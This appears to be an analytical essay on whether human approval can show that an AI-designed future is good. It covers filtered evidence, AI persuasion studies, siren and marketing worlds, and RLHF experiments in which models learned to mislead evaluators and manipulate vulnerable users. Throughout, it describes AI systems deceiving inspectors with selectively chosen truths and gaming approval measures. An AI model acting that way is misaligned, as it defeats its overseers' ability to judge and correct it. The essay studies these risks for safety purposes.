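Grossman and Milgrom's model may fit the engineers' case better in one respect, since an AI that designed a world presumably knows a lot about its faults. The model is good news for the engineers only if they can check what the AI tells them and notice what it leaves out. If listeners can't check, every speaker will claim to have the best world. Listeners can also miss an omission, as the buyers did who never asked about the computer's faulty hard drive.

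She also has to believe that the speaker knows the missing fact. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a curfew, and a 30 percent chance that the speaker knows whether there is one. A speaker who knows there is no curfew proves it. If she hears nothing, either there is a curfew, with probability 0.4, or there is none and the speaker doesn't know it, with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The chance that the city has no curfew is now 0.42 ÷ 0.82, or about 51 percent. If 50 percent is enough for her, she approves, even if the speaker is hiding a curfew.

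Even if all these conditions hold, a speaker's silence on a subject suggests concealment only if an honest speaker would have been sure to bring it up. To draw this inference, the listener also has to know which way the speaker wants to sway her, and the engineers don't know whether their AI is friendly.

People seem to be less suspicious of silence than they should be according to the theory. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had one player choose whether to reveal a number to another player, who had to guess it if it was withheld. The first player earned more when the guess was high. Players often withheld low numbers, and the guessers then tended to guess too high.

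### Counting what the speaker left out

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" who wants to sell you a box that may or may not contain a diamond. He can make only true statements but may leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones. If you have to raise your estimate every time he produces such a fact, he can apparently lead you to any conclusion he likes.

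Yudkowsky answers that you should also update on how the speaker chose what to say. In his example, a coin is equally likely to have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, you can conclude that the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

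A third rule is closer to the way a selective speaker describes a city. Suppose that whenever the flips include at least three heads, he picks three of them at random and reports them. A coin that favours heads produces at least three in 99.7 percent of cases, and one that favours tails does so in 70 percent, so his report should move you only to odds of about 1.4 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he had a thousand flips to choose from, either coin would almost certainly supply three heads, and his report would be worthless as evidence.

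A world contains far more than a thousand facts. A listener who treats the pleasant facts she hears as a random sample will overestimate how good the world is, and the more facts the speaker has to choose from, the larger her error will be. A long list of pleasant facts should barely affect her if she takes into account that the speaker chose them for being pleasant.

A favourable fact can even count against the speaker's case. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* treats each argument as a data point and shows that a listener who knows that somebody has filtered the data can rationally lower her estimate in response to a favourable argument. If a keen salesman's best point about a city is that the rubbish is collected on time, she has reason to think worse of the city.

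Allowing for selection is much harder when the listener doesn't know the speaker's rule. Demski raises a mathematical difficulty for the Bayesian treatment itself in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*. There is also a practical difficulty, because the listener needs some idea of which rules the speaker might be following and how likely each is, and a speaker much cleverer than she is may follow a rule that would never occur to her.

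### Conversations that changed people's minds

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and give their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, argued with some of them for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, and talked with the rest about something unrelated.

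In the original results, belief fell further among people who heard the counterarguments than among those who did not, by 16.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. Two months later, the effect in the first experiment had not measurably faded. Costello, Pennycook and Rand issued corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and still estimated the reduction at about 20 percent.

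The AI did this almost entirely with true statements. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the claims evaluated as true, 0.8 percent as misleading and none as false. The experiment therefore gives some support to the merit reading of universal persuasion, which holds that accurate information persuades people because it is accurate. But in the first experiment, only 27 percent of the people who heard the counterarguments ended up below the midpoint of the scale, and most people who heard them still leaned towards believing the theory.

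AI models shifted voters' preferences between candidates less in the United States than in Canada or Poland. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for one of the two main candidates in elections in all three countries, and also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports the American result, from more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes with a model arguing for Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

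About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). According to a commentary quoted there, the models spread inaccuracies even when explicitly instructed to be truthful. The engineers assume that their AI cannot lie, which such an instruction does not guarantee.

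### More claims, and less accurate ones

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an AI persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The model argued for a fixed position using one of eight strategies.

Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, shifting opinion by 10.6 percentage points compared with a control group. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted it by 8.3 points. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to reframe the issue in moral terms were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction.

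On average, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under an informative strategy, compared with 78 percent under other strategies.

The false claims don't seem to explain the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that the inaccurate ones helped. If persuasion depends on how many claims a speaker can make, a ban on lying may make an AI only slightly less persuasive on any subject where true claims are plentiful.

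The experiment also included something close to an automated search for the right words. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. The replies did not have to be true. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 for models from leading developers. The researchers suggest that the developers' models may produce more similar replies, leaving less to choose from.

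Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. If tailoring adds so little, one good message may persuade people nearly as well as thousands of individual ones, at least with present models.

It is less clear whether the listener needs to talk back. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations between 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

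### AI against experts

A stronger test compares AI with people who are good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In three of the experiments, an AI or a human argued for one of ten British policies by text, usually for about 14 minutes. The people they were trying to persuade did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

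| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 past conversations (median); a week with the issues | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | At least semifinalists in a major international competition; about 8 hours of research | 8.3 |
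| Coached elite debaters | About 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to supply information | About 12.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues they thought they could argue best, and the top human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching made them use more facts, but the improvement in their results was too small to be statistically significant.

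The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. It usually sent nearly 300 words almost at once, while an elite debater took a minute and a half to write 54. These limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI's results then matched those of the coached debaters. This suggests that the AI had been winning mainly because it could say more, not because it had found a special way to persuade people.

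Listeners were poor at judging whether a persuader's claims were true. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt lied to, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A listener who can't tell true claims from false ones also can't make the careful inferences from a persuader's silence that Grossman and Milgrom had in mind.

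In the fourth experiment, listeners could give part or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked with professional fundraisers. Donations of real money are better evidence than questionnaire answers, but giving up a pound is a much smaller decision than approving a new civilisation.

The effects faded over the following months. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 people from the policy experiments for their opinions again, mostly about ten months after the conversation. In that group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

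### Arguing for a falsehood with true statements

Most of these experiments let the AI say false things, so they don't show how far choosing which true statements to make can move people by itself. The best evidence comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. Another AI fact-checked the theories and classified about nine in ten as false.

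When GPT-4o had permission to invent evidence, it was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against them. In the next experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6.

Part of this drop occurred because the AI didn't try to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it should have, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Even when it did try, it had only 64 percent of the effect of the version that could invent evidence.

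The truth constraint greatly reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The AI could still mislead people with true statements, for example by putting two true claims side by side so that they implied a false one. A fact-checker who looks at one sentence at a time will miss this. In all three experiments with GPT-4o, the conversations with the most accurate claims still increased belief in the theories by 5 to 12 points.

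The experiment is an imperfect test of purely true speech because about 6 percent of the claims the AI made for the theories under the truth constraint were still false. Accuracy also wasn't randomly assigned across conversations, so the more accurate ones may have been about theories that offer more true facts to work with. The researchers treat all the results of the truth-constrained experiment as exploratory because they didn't register it separately in advance.

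In a later experiment with newer models, the results depended heavily on the developer. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Corrections also worked well. In the first three experiments, people who had heard the case for a theory then talked with an AI that rebutted the false claims. The researchers report that in the first two, these people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

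These results favour the merit reading more than the earlier ones do, because true statements made a much stronger case for true conclusions than for false ones. But a bad world may be easier to defend truthfully than a false conspiracy theory. Almost every relevant fact counts against the claim that the moon landings were a hoax, while a speaker praising the city under curfew could say many true things in its favour. So I expect a ban on lying would protect people voting on a world less than it protected listeners in these conversations.

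### From an average shift to every listener

A universal persuader has to work on everyone in the group, and none of these systems came close. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, 48 percent of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human persuaders. That is a striking effect for a 15-minute conversation, but the AI still failed to persuade more than half of the people who had opposed the policy.

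Persuading everyone is much harder than persuading most people. If an AI had a 48 percent chance of winning over each of ten opponents, independently of the others, it would win over all ten about once in 1,500 attempts. Even a 99 percent chance with each person would produce a unanimous vote among a hundred people only 37 percent of the time. Real listeners are not independent, since people who share a doubt tend to hold out together, but a speaker with a high average success rate can still fall far short of persuading everyone.

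Winning a majority is easier than persuading everyone. Suppose 40 percent of a group already favour a plan and 60 percent oppose it. If the AI converts 48 percent of the opponents and loses none of its supporters, the vote will be 69 percent in favour. Persuaders no better than those we already have could therefore defeat an approval test that needs only a majority, especially if people vote soon after listening.

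The experiments probably exaggerate in some ways what an AI could do in a real vote, because the listeners were paid volunteers, many had no strong stake in the question, and nobody argued the other side. They may also understate it, because the conversations were short. Nobody has shown whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

### More capable speakers

In the largest study, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a hundredfold increase would add only about 3 points. But among models that their developers had refined with further training, size made no reliable difference, and two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. Better training methods might therefore improve persuasion faster than greater size does.

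Listeners may also reach the limit of what they can take in. Across the 2025 and 2026 experiments, the AI persuaded by supplying more claims, and the 2026 results fit a curve on which each equal gain requires multiplying the number of claims by the same factor. Going from 12 to 37 claims added about 4 points. Another gain of that size would take more than a hundred claims in a conversation, and people can read only so fast.

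This limit applies to the method that present models use. A much more capable speaker might find a few statements that matter more to a listener than a hundred ordinary ones, or understand her well enough to make tailoring statements to her worthwhile. The experiments can't rule this out, because no speaker in them was that capable. They are good evidence about models available up to the spring of 2026, but only weak evidence about an AI that could design a civilisation.

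Kamenica and Gentzkow's limit would still hold for such an AI, however clever, because it comes from the way the listener reasons. A rational listener who starts at a probability of 0.3, needs 0.5 to approve and knows how the speaker chose the report will approve at most 60 percent of the time. The people in the experiments were not like that listener, since they could barely tell true claims from false ones. Even so, they moved by only about 13 points, and most of that shift was gone within a year. They would have ended up practically certain if each of the AI's 37 claims had doubled their odds, as each freely reported head does for Yudkowsky's coin.

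## Why human approval may fail as a test of friendliness

If an unfriendly AI could win universal approval only once in a million attempts, premise 6 would be true, but the approval test would still be worth using. The engineers therefore need to know how often unfriendly AIs would win approval, as well as whether they could.

### How much a yes should count for

Suppose the engineers think their AI has a 10 percent chance of being friendly, and that a friendly AI would win approval 99 percent of the time. Of 1,000 such AIs, about 100 would be friendly, and 99 of those would win approval. If unfriendly AIs win approval 5 percent of the time, 45 of the other 900 would too, so 99 of the 144 approved AIs, or about 69 percent, would be friendly. If unfriendly AIs win approval 95 percent of the time, 855 of them would be approved, and only about 10.4 percent of all approved AIs would be friendly.

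| How often unfriendly AIs win approval | Chance the AI is friendly after a yes | Chance after a no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 69% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 10.4% | 2.2% |

A no is strong evidence of unfriendliness in every row, because friendly AIs are assumed to win approval 99 percent of the time. That figure may be too high if good futures tend to frighten people. Suppose friendly AIs win only 60 percent of the time and unfriendly ones, which care more about winning, 95 percent. A yes would then be evidence against friendliness, lowering its probability from 10 percent to 6.6 percent.

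Unfriendly AIs also differ in how well they can win votes. Suppose half are crude and win 5 percent of the time, while the other half are skilled and win 95 percent of the time. If people vote yes, the chance that the AI is friendly rises from 10 to 18 percent, but the chance that it is unfriendly and skilled rises from 45 to 78 percent. The vote mostly removes the crude AIs, which the engineers might have caught anyway.

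More listeners help only if their votes are independent evidence. With the figures in the last row of the table, a hundred independent approvals would raise the chance of friendliness to about 87 percent. But the AI chose the same description for all hundred listeners, so if something is well hidden in it, most of them will probably miss it.

The engineers can't easily find out which row of the table applies to them. They could measure how often weaker AIs fool people, but a stronger one may fool them much more often. A ban on lying may not lower that rate enough, because an AI can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them.

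### An honest AI that chooses the worlds

Armstrong's thought experiment about an honest but hostile AI, in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, is a reason to expect the figure to be high. He uses "inspection criteria" for everything the inspectors bring to the task, including their values, the places they think of looking, how they follow up a first impression, any summary statistics they use, and their cleverest plans for finding out what is really going on.

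However good these criteria are, they are far simpler than a future universe. The AI can therefore look for a world that satisfies them but contains as much suffering as possible in the aspects they don't cover. Armstrong thinks a superintelligent AI would probably succeed unless the criteria were perfect. Perfect criteria would have to include a good account of what is valuable, and people who had such an account would already have solved the problem of making AI friendly.

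A simple inspection can still be reliable. A blood test is much simpler than a body, but it detects many diseases because they leave traces in the blood. If one place in a hundred contained obvious suffering, an inspector who looked at 500 places chosen at random would miss all of it less than 1 percent of the time. An AI could get suffering past this inspector only if people failed to recognise it when they looked straight at it, or if it was so rare that sampling missed it. In a large enough universe, even a small fraction could be an enormous amount of suffering.

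Armstrong also imagines how he could be won over himself. The siren world at first looks complicated, wrong and frightening, but there is a hint of something that makes him want to look further. He then finds patterns from which he seems to learn about goodness as well as about the world. They confirm ideas about a worthwhile life that he had never managed to put into words. Whenever he has a doubt, he investigates and finds an answer that makes him trust the AI more.

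An inspector who had read that a good future would look scary at first might find a description that shocked her at first especially convincing. She would take the shock as a sign of honesty and be proud of having worked through it.

Armstrong then argues that siren worlds are a problem even without a hostile AI. If such an AI could design them, they exist among the possible worlds whether or not anyone does, and a thorough enough search will find them even if they are very rare. Suppose that every million possible worlds include a thousand really good ones that score 90 out of 100 with the inspectors, and one siren world that scores 99. Someone who ranks the million by score and takes the top one will always get the siren world.

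One commenter thought that friendly AIs should be more common than AIs that set out to seduce us. The commenter reasoned that an AI that cares about human values in general will also care about us, whereas a seducer needs a special interest in what attracts us and none in what is good for us. Armstrong replied that rarity doesn't matter, because siren worlds are dangerous due to their high scores. This is a good reply for someone searching through worlds, but it is weaker for engineers with a single AI, who need to know how likely that AI is to be hostile, because that likelihood depends on how rare such AIs are.

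Another commenter argued that such dangerous worlds may not be so rare. An almost friendly AI might build a world that gets most things right but one vital thing wrong. Such a world could look like a siren world to an inspector, and there are many more ways to get friendliness slightly wrong than to get it right.

### Marketing worlds and Goodhart's law

Armstrong worries that a search for the highest-scoring world favors whatever impresses the inspector. A world at the top of that ranking is called a *marketing world*. Nobody has planted any evil in it, but it may be terrible in every respect that the inspector doesn't see. This worry applies even if good worlds outnumber siren worlds. Armstrong grants that they may well do so, and it seems easier to be happy than to be miserable and fake happiness convincingly.

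He compares two superintelligences that want to impress the same observer. One has a population of happy people and largely leaves them alone. The other has human-like puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything, and the observer can't tell that it controls them. The second will probably score higher on any measure the observer can check from outside, because happy people still quarrel and sulk, and they don't always smile or say they are happy.

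This is a version of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Exam results may be a good measure of a school's teaching until the school starts teaching only what is in the exam.

The same principle applies when there are more stages of inspection. If the engineers filter worlds by a summary score, then run automated checks, and then have people look briefly at the results, the search will find worlds that score well, pass the checks and appeal to those people.

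A commenter who had studied machine learning suggested calling this overfitting, which is when a model fits accidental features of its data instead of the pattern behind them. Armstrong thought the resemblance was close but not exact. The error comes from the search's target rather than from noise. The search succeeds in finding a world that people will approve of, but the target should have been a good world.

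Years later, another commenter related the post to Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart problems. To this commenter, the hostile AI that designs a siren world seemed to be an *adversarial* case, in which someone with other goals exploits the measure. Siren and marketing worlds that a search turns up without a designer seemed to be *regressional* or *extremal* cases, or both. In a regressional case, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In an extremal case, the score works well over the ordinary range but stops tracking what people care about when it is pushed to extremes.

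Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton produced this effect in an experiment in 2022. They used a large reward model, which is a program that scores an AI's answers, to stand in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the best-scoring one, a simple formula described the large model's score:

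R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from where they started, and α and β are positive constants. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If the curve continued far enough, it would return to its starting value at *d* = α/β and then fall below it. Because the "true" score came from another reward model, the experiment shows how one measure diverges from another. Human judgement might diverge from real value sooner or later than that.

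### Whether good things come together

The longest objection in the discussion of *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* came from a commenter who accepted that siren worlds are possible but doubted that marketing worlds are. He argued that the things people value tend to occur together, so if he asked only for a world with a low abortion rate, he would expect it also to have less poverty, less sexism and fewer sexually transmitted diseases.

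Armstrong replied that the world with the lowest possible abortion rate would have no conceptions, or no people. Even if a world can have a lot of two good things, the world with the most of one may have little of the other.

The commenter said this only showed the need to ask for more. He would specify wealth, liberty, education, happiness and so on, and he couldn't see why a world with all of these would lack people. Someone who asks for a fast, efficient and durable car will get an aerodynamic one without mentioning its shape, because a brick-shaped car of equal speed would be harder to build. Similarly, an AI would have to do extra work to make a society that was full of crime but excellent in every respect the inspectors had listed.

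Having people inspect a future world before approving it is a strong reply to the idea that an AI will ruin whatever they forget to mention. But the inspectors see only how that world appears to them, so they may approve one that merely looks good. A car buyer can avoid the same mistake about speed by driving the car and measuring how fast it goes.

Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort to divide between making a world good, *g*, and making it look good, *s*. Each has diminishing returns, and the inspector's score is √*g* + *k*√*s*, where *k* is how strongly she responds to display. The AI gets the highest score by setting *g* = 100/(1 + *k*²). That puts 90 units into real quality if *k* is 1/3, 50 if *k* is 1, and only 10 if *k* is 3. The commenter's car is a case of low *k*, and Armstrong's puppets are a case of high *k*. A more capable AI would probably be better at display, which raises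 *k*, and people have no obvious way to lower it as quickly.

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a related result about an AI that optimises some of the things a person values and ignores the rest. They identified conditions under which the person can end up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, this happens when all the valued things draw on shared resources, so the AI can keep increasing the things it optimises by taking resources from the things it ignores. The commenter's examples suggest that many human goods aren't like this, since education and health support each other. That is surely right at moderate levels, but a very powerful optimiser may push well past the levels at which anyone has observed this mutual support.

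### Control and liberty

Armstrong thought the most likely defect of a marketing world was hidden control of the people in it. The more an AI controls how people look and behave, the better it can make their world appear, so it would deny them real freedom whenever that freedom would make the world look worse.

The commenter answered that total control is incompatible with liberty, and that liberty is an obvious thing to ask for. Armstrong challenged him to define liberty in computer code. The commenter thought anyone who could build such an AI could surely get it to understand a word that hundreds of millions of people use. If necessary, they could simulate the brain of a philosophy student and have the AI avoid whatever the student considered an offence against liberty. Armstrong replied that the hard part was deciding which ways of questioning the student were acceptable, since an AI might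 choose questions to get answers that suited its goals.

Since 2014, language models have made the commenter's view of understanding more plausible, because they can discuss liberty competently without a definition in code. *Dialogue* is a forum conversation about whether goodness is a "natural abstraction", a concept that very different learners would all arrive at because it fits the structure of the world. One speaker goes further and thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good.

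If that is right, a model that has learned part of human morality may have learned most of the rest, which supports the argument that good things come together. But Armstrong had already said that an AI's understanding of liberty is useless unless it is motivated to act on it. An AI that understands goodness well is also better equipped to imitate it. The claim about models would help the engineers much more if it covered the models' aims, but a model's words are weak evidence of its aims for the same reason that a vote is.

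### Whether looking better makes a world worse

Another commenter found a gap in Armstrong's reasoning. Armstrong shows that the world the inspectors rate highest is unlikely to be the one with the highest real value, but it doesn't follow that its real value is low. If ratings and real value were unrelated among the worlds that pass a basic inspection, choosing the highest-rated world would on average be no worse than choosing one of those worlds at random. And since the ratings are people's best attempt to estimate real value, the highest-rated world should be somewhat better than a random one.

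The commenter is right about this. Suppose that B is A plus an error, and that A and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A world that looks ten points better than average will then be five points better on average. If the errors are occasionally huge, the top-ranked world will usually be there because of error, and its expected value will be close to the average, though not below it.

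Two further assumptions would put it below average. One is that making a world look good takes resources away from making it good, as in the model above. Armstrong appealed to this when he said that a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples. The other is that some bad things, such as secret control over the inhabitants, directly make a world look better. Another participant combined these ideas, arguing that ordinary worlds that seem better tend to be better, but that once a world already seems excellent, exploiting the inspector's mistakes may be the easiest way to make it seem better still. Real improvements get harder to find as a world gets better, while human biases stay about as easy to exploit. He added that the result might still be a very good world, though not as good as it could have been.

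One participant doubted even the example of the puppets. He imagined people who know that their existence depends on impressing an inspector, so they fill the visible parts of their society with flashing lights and live as they like in private. He thought that such a world could impress the inspector more than the puppets did, particularly if the inspector could learn whether anyone was under compulsion, and that its people would be fairly well off. Armstrong answered that an AI willing to sacrifice people's happiness for appearances would still have an advantage over one that wasn't. That seems right if the sacrifice is invisible, but the advantage is smaller if misery tends to show.

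Armstrong gives good reasons to distrust the top-ranked world, but he doesn't show that it is usually terrible. If everyone approved of a mediocre world, the test would still have failed, because the engineers wanted to know whether the AI was friendly. But this would be much less frightening than everyone approving of a siren world.

### Defining goodness by what people would decide

Armstrong got the idea of siren worlds from an attempt to specify an AI's goals through human judgement. Bostrom coined the term *indirect normativity* for specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (forum encyclopedia entry *Indirect normativity*). Coherent extrapolated volition is an example.

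Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal precisely. His method starts with detailed records of one person and uses the simplest mathematical model that predicts those records to stand in for the person. It then describes a situation in which the modelled person has a computer of unlimited power and as much time as they want. The AI should pursue whatever goal the modelled person finally writes down. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution.

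Armstrong described siren worlds as a danger for "something like" the search in Christiano's proposal. Christiano objected that his proposal searched exhaustively only for mathematical descriptions of physics and human brains, not for good worlds. He also saw no reason to make the process that finds candidate worlds more powerful than the process that evaluates them. Armstrong replied that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation would require solving the problem of value. Christiano answered that neither requires an AI if the whole process is hypothetical and serves only to define what "good" means.

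Christiano was right that the definition doesn't tell anyone to rank worlds by how attractive they look. But the person in the hypothetical situation, who has an unlimited computer, might ask it for the most appealing world or the most convincing argument and be deceived by the answer. A careful person who had read about siren worlds would be less likely than most to be deceived.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky rejected the idea of defining the good world as the one a human would favour when looking through a fixed window. His alternative, extrapolated volition, relies on people's reflection, and what they learn doesn't depend on the world being offered. But an AI would have to predict this reflection, and exact predictions of very long deliberation might be impossible to compute. The engineers would also have to trust the AI's prediction, so they would still face the original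 problem of whether they can trust the AI.

A commenter posed this difficulty as a dilemma. If the engineers trust an AI that answers questions, they could just ask it to learn what is good and explain it to them, but if they don't trust it, they shouldn't have it explore possible futures. Armstrong took this as another argument against getting work out of an AI that is confined but not friendly. The engineers might reply that they are undecided and that the vote is meant to settle whether to trust the AI. The Bayesian figures show when a vote could settle that. An AI skilled enough to design a civilisation probably belongs near the bottom of the table.

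### When inspection changes the inspector

An AI can fool the inspector, but a long inspection can also change her values. The AI can therefore get her approval either by finding a world that suits her values or by showing her things that change her values to suit the world it already prefers.

Suppose an AI seeks human approval for a world without wild places. A listener who loves her valley would at first vote against it. Day after day, the AI tells her about the lives of people in the planned city, until she cares more about them than about the valley. Everything it says is true, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. She then sincerely votes for the new world, perhaps with a perfect understanding of it, even though it is a disaster by the values she had at the start.

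In Armstrong's account of the siren world, the inspector feels that she is discovering what she valued all along, but she can't tell from that feeling whether she has discovered a value or acquired one. Asking her afterwards doesn't settle the question, because people can be just as glad to have changed their minds after a bad education as after a good one.

Inspecting a simulated future can also do harm before anyone votes on it. One commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* imagined people using simulated futures to make a minor choice, such as which shoelace to tie first. In one of these futures, an AI has taken over the world to make paperclips. Because people in the past will look at its world, it covers the earth with billboards that carry persuasive arguments for building the AI and instructions for doing so. An inspector looks at a random spot, reads a billboard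 and follows the instructions.

The scenario is far-fetched because it requires simulations accurate enough to include messages from an AI that doesn't exist yet. A milder version is more plausible, in which anyone who studies a detailed description of a future will remember its ideas even if they reject it, and could later act on them. The engineers couldn't undo this effect on the thousand listeners by throwing away their ballots.

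### A sincere AI that is wrong

An AI that is itself mistaken can also win approval for a bad world. Some writers on AI safety worry that a well-meaning AI could reach a wrong answer to a hard ethical question and then persuade everyone of it. This AI wouldn't be friendly, however good its intentions, because friendliness depends on whether an AI's actions are good for people.

Suppose the AI concludes that only the intensity of pleasure matters. It explains its reasoning openly, answers every objection and persuades the best philosophers alive. People then remake the world accordingly, and perhaps make the change permanent. If friendship and understanding also mattered, most of what was valuable could be lost, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, where value is a product of several factors and one factor near zero brings the total near zero. A test for deception wouldn't help, because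 the AI believes what it says, and on most accounts of manipulation it hasn't manipulated anyone.

Moral philosophy has no clear way to check an answer, so people judge arguments largely by whether they find them convincing. A developer who wanted to make an AI better at philosophy might have it write arguments and pay professional philosophers to grade them. The AI would then learn to write whatever persuades philosophers, including both sound arguments and unsound ones whose flaws philosophers tend to miss.

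At present, an expert's acceptance of an argument is decent evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose 60 percent of the arguments that reach a group of experts are sound, and the experts accept 60 percent of the sound ones and 10 percent of the unsound ones. An argument they accept is then 90 percent likely to be sound. Now suppose a very persuasive AI writes the arguments, 60 percent of which are still sound, and the experts accept 95 percent of the sound ones and 50 percent of the unsound ones. They accept more sound arguments than before, but an accepted argument is only 74 percent likely to be sound.

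Experts who noticed this might stop letting arguments change their minds, as many laypeople sensibly do when a clever stranger tries to convince them of something odd. That would protect them from a mistaken AI, but they would also lose one of the main ways people correct their mistakes.

AI systems may already be better at persuasion than at moral insight. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 462* that there is definitive evidence that AI systems out-persuade experts. Researchers can easily measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after, but nobody can measure skill at ethics in the same way without already having the answers.

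Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful. It suggests that AI might make fewer of the philosophical errors that could lose nearly all of the future's value. It proposes testing AI methods on questions with checkable answers, then using the best ones on questions whose answers can't be checked. This is reasonable if both kinds of question require the same abilities, but it would not detect an AI that reasoned well about everything checkable and had one bad starting assumption about value.

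### Models trained on approval

Developers already use human approval on a large scale to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The results give some evidence about what happens when a system optimises for approval, although people are judging answers rather than worlds.

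In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people it was right but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

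Nobody had told the model to mislead. It learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. These outputs resemble marketing worlds more than siren worlds, because the errors were by-products of training for approval. The experiment used models that are now old and gave people little time to judge the outputs. The increase in accepted errors is still the relevant quantity in the engineers' table, where a higher approval rate for bad candidates makes approval weaker evidence that a candidate is good.

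In another 2024 study, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users when this earned good feedback. Even if only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Neither an average approval score nor a check of a few ordinary conversations would reveal this. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so with real people.

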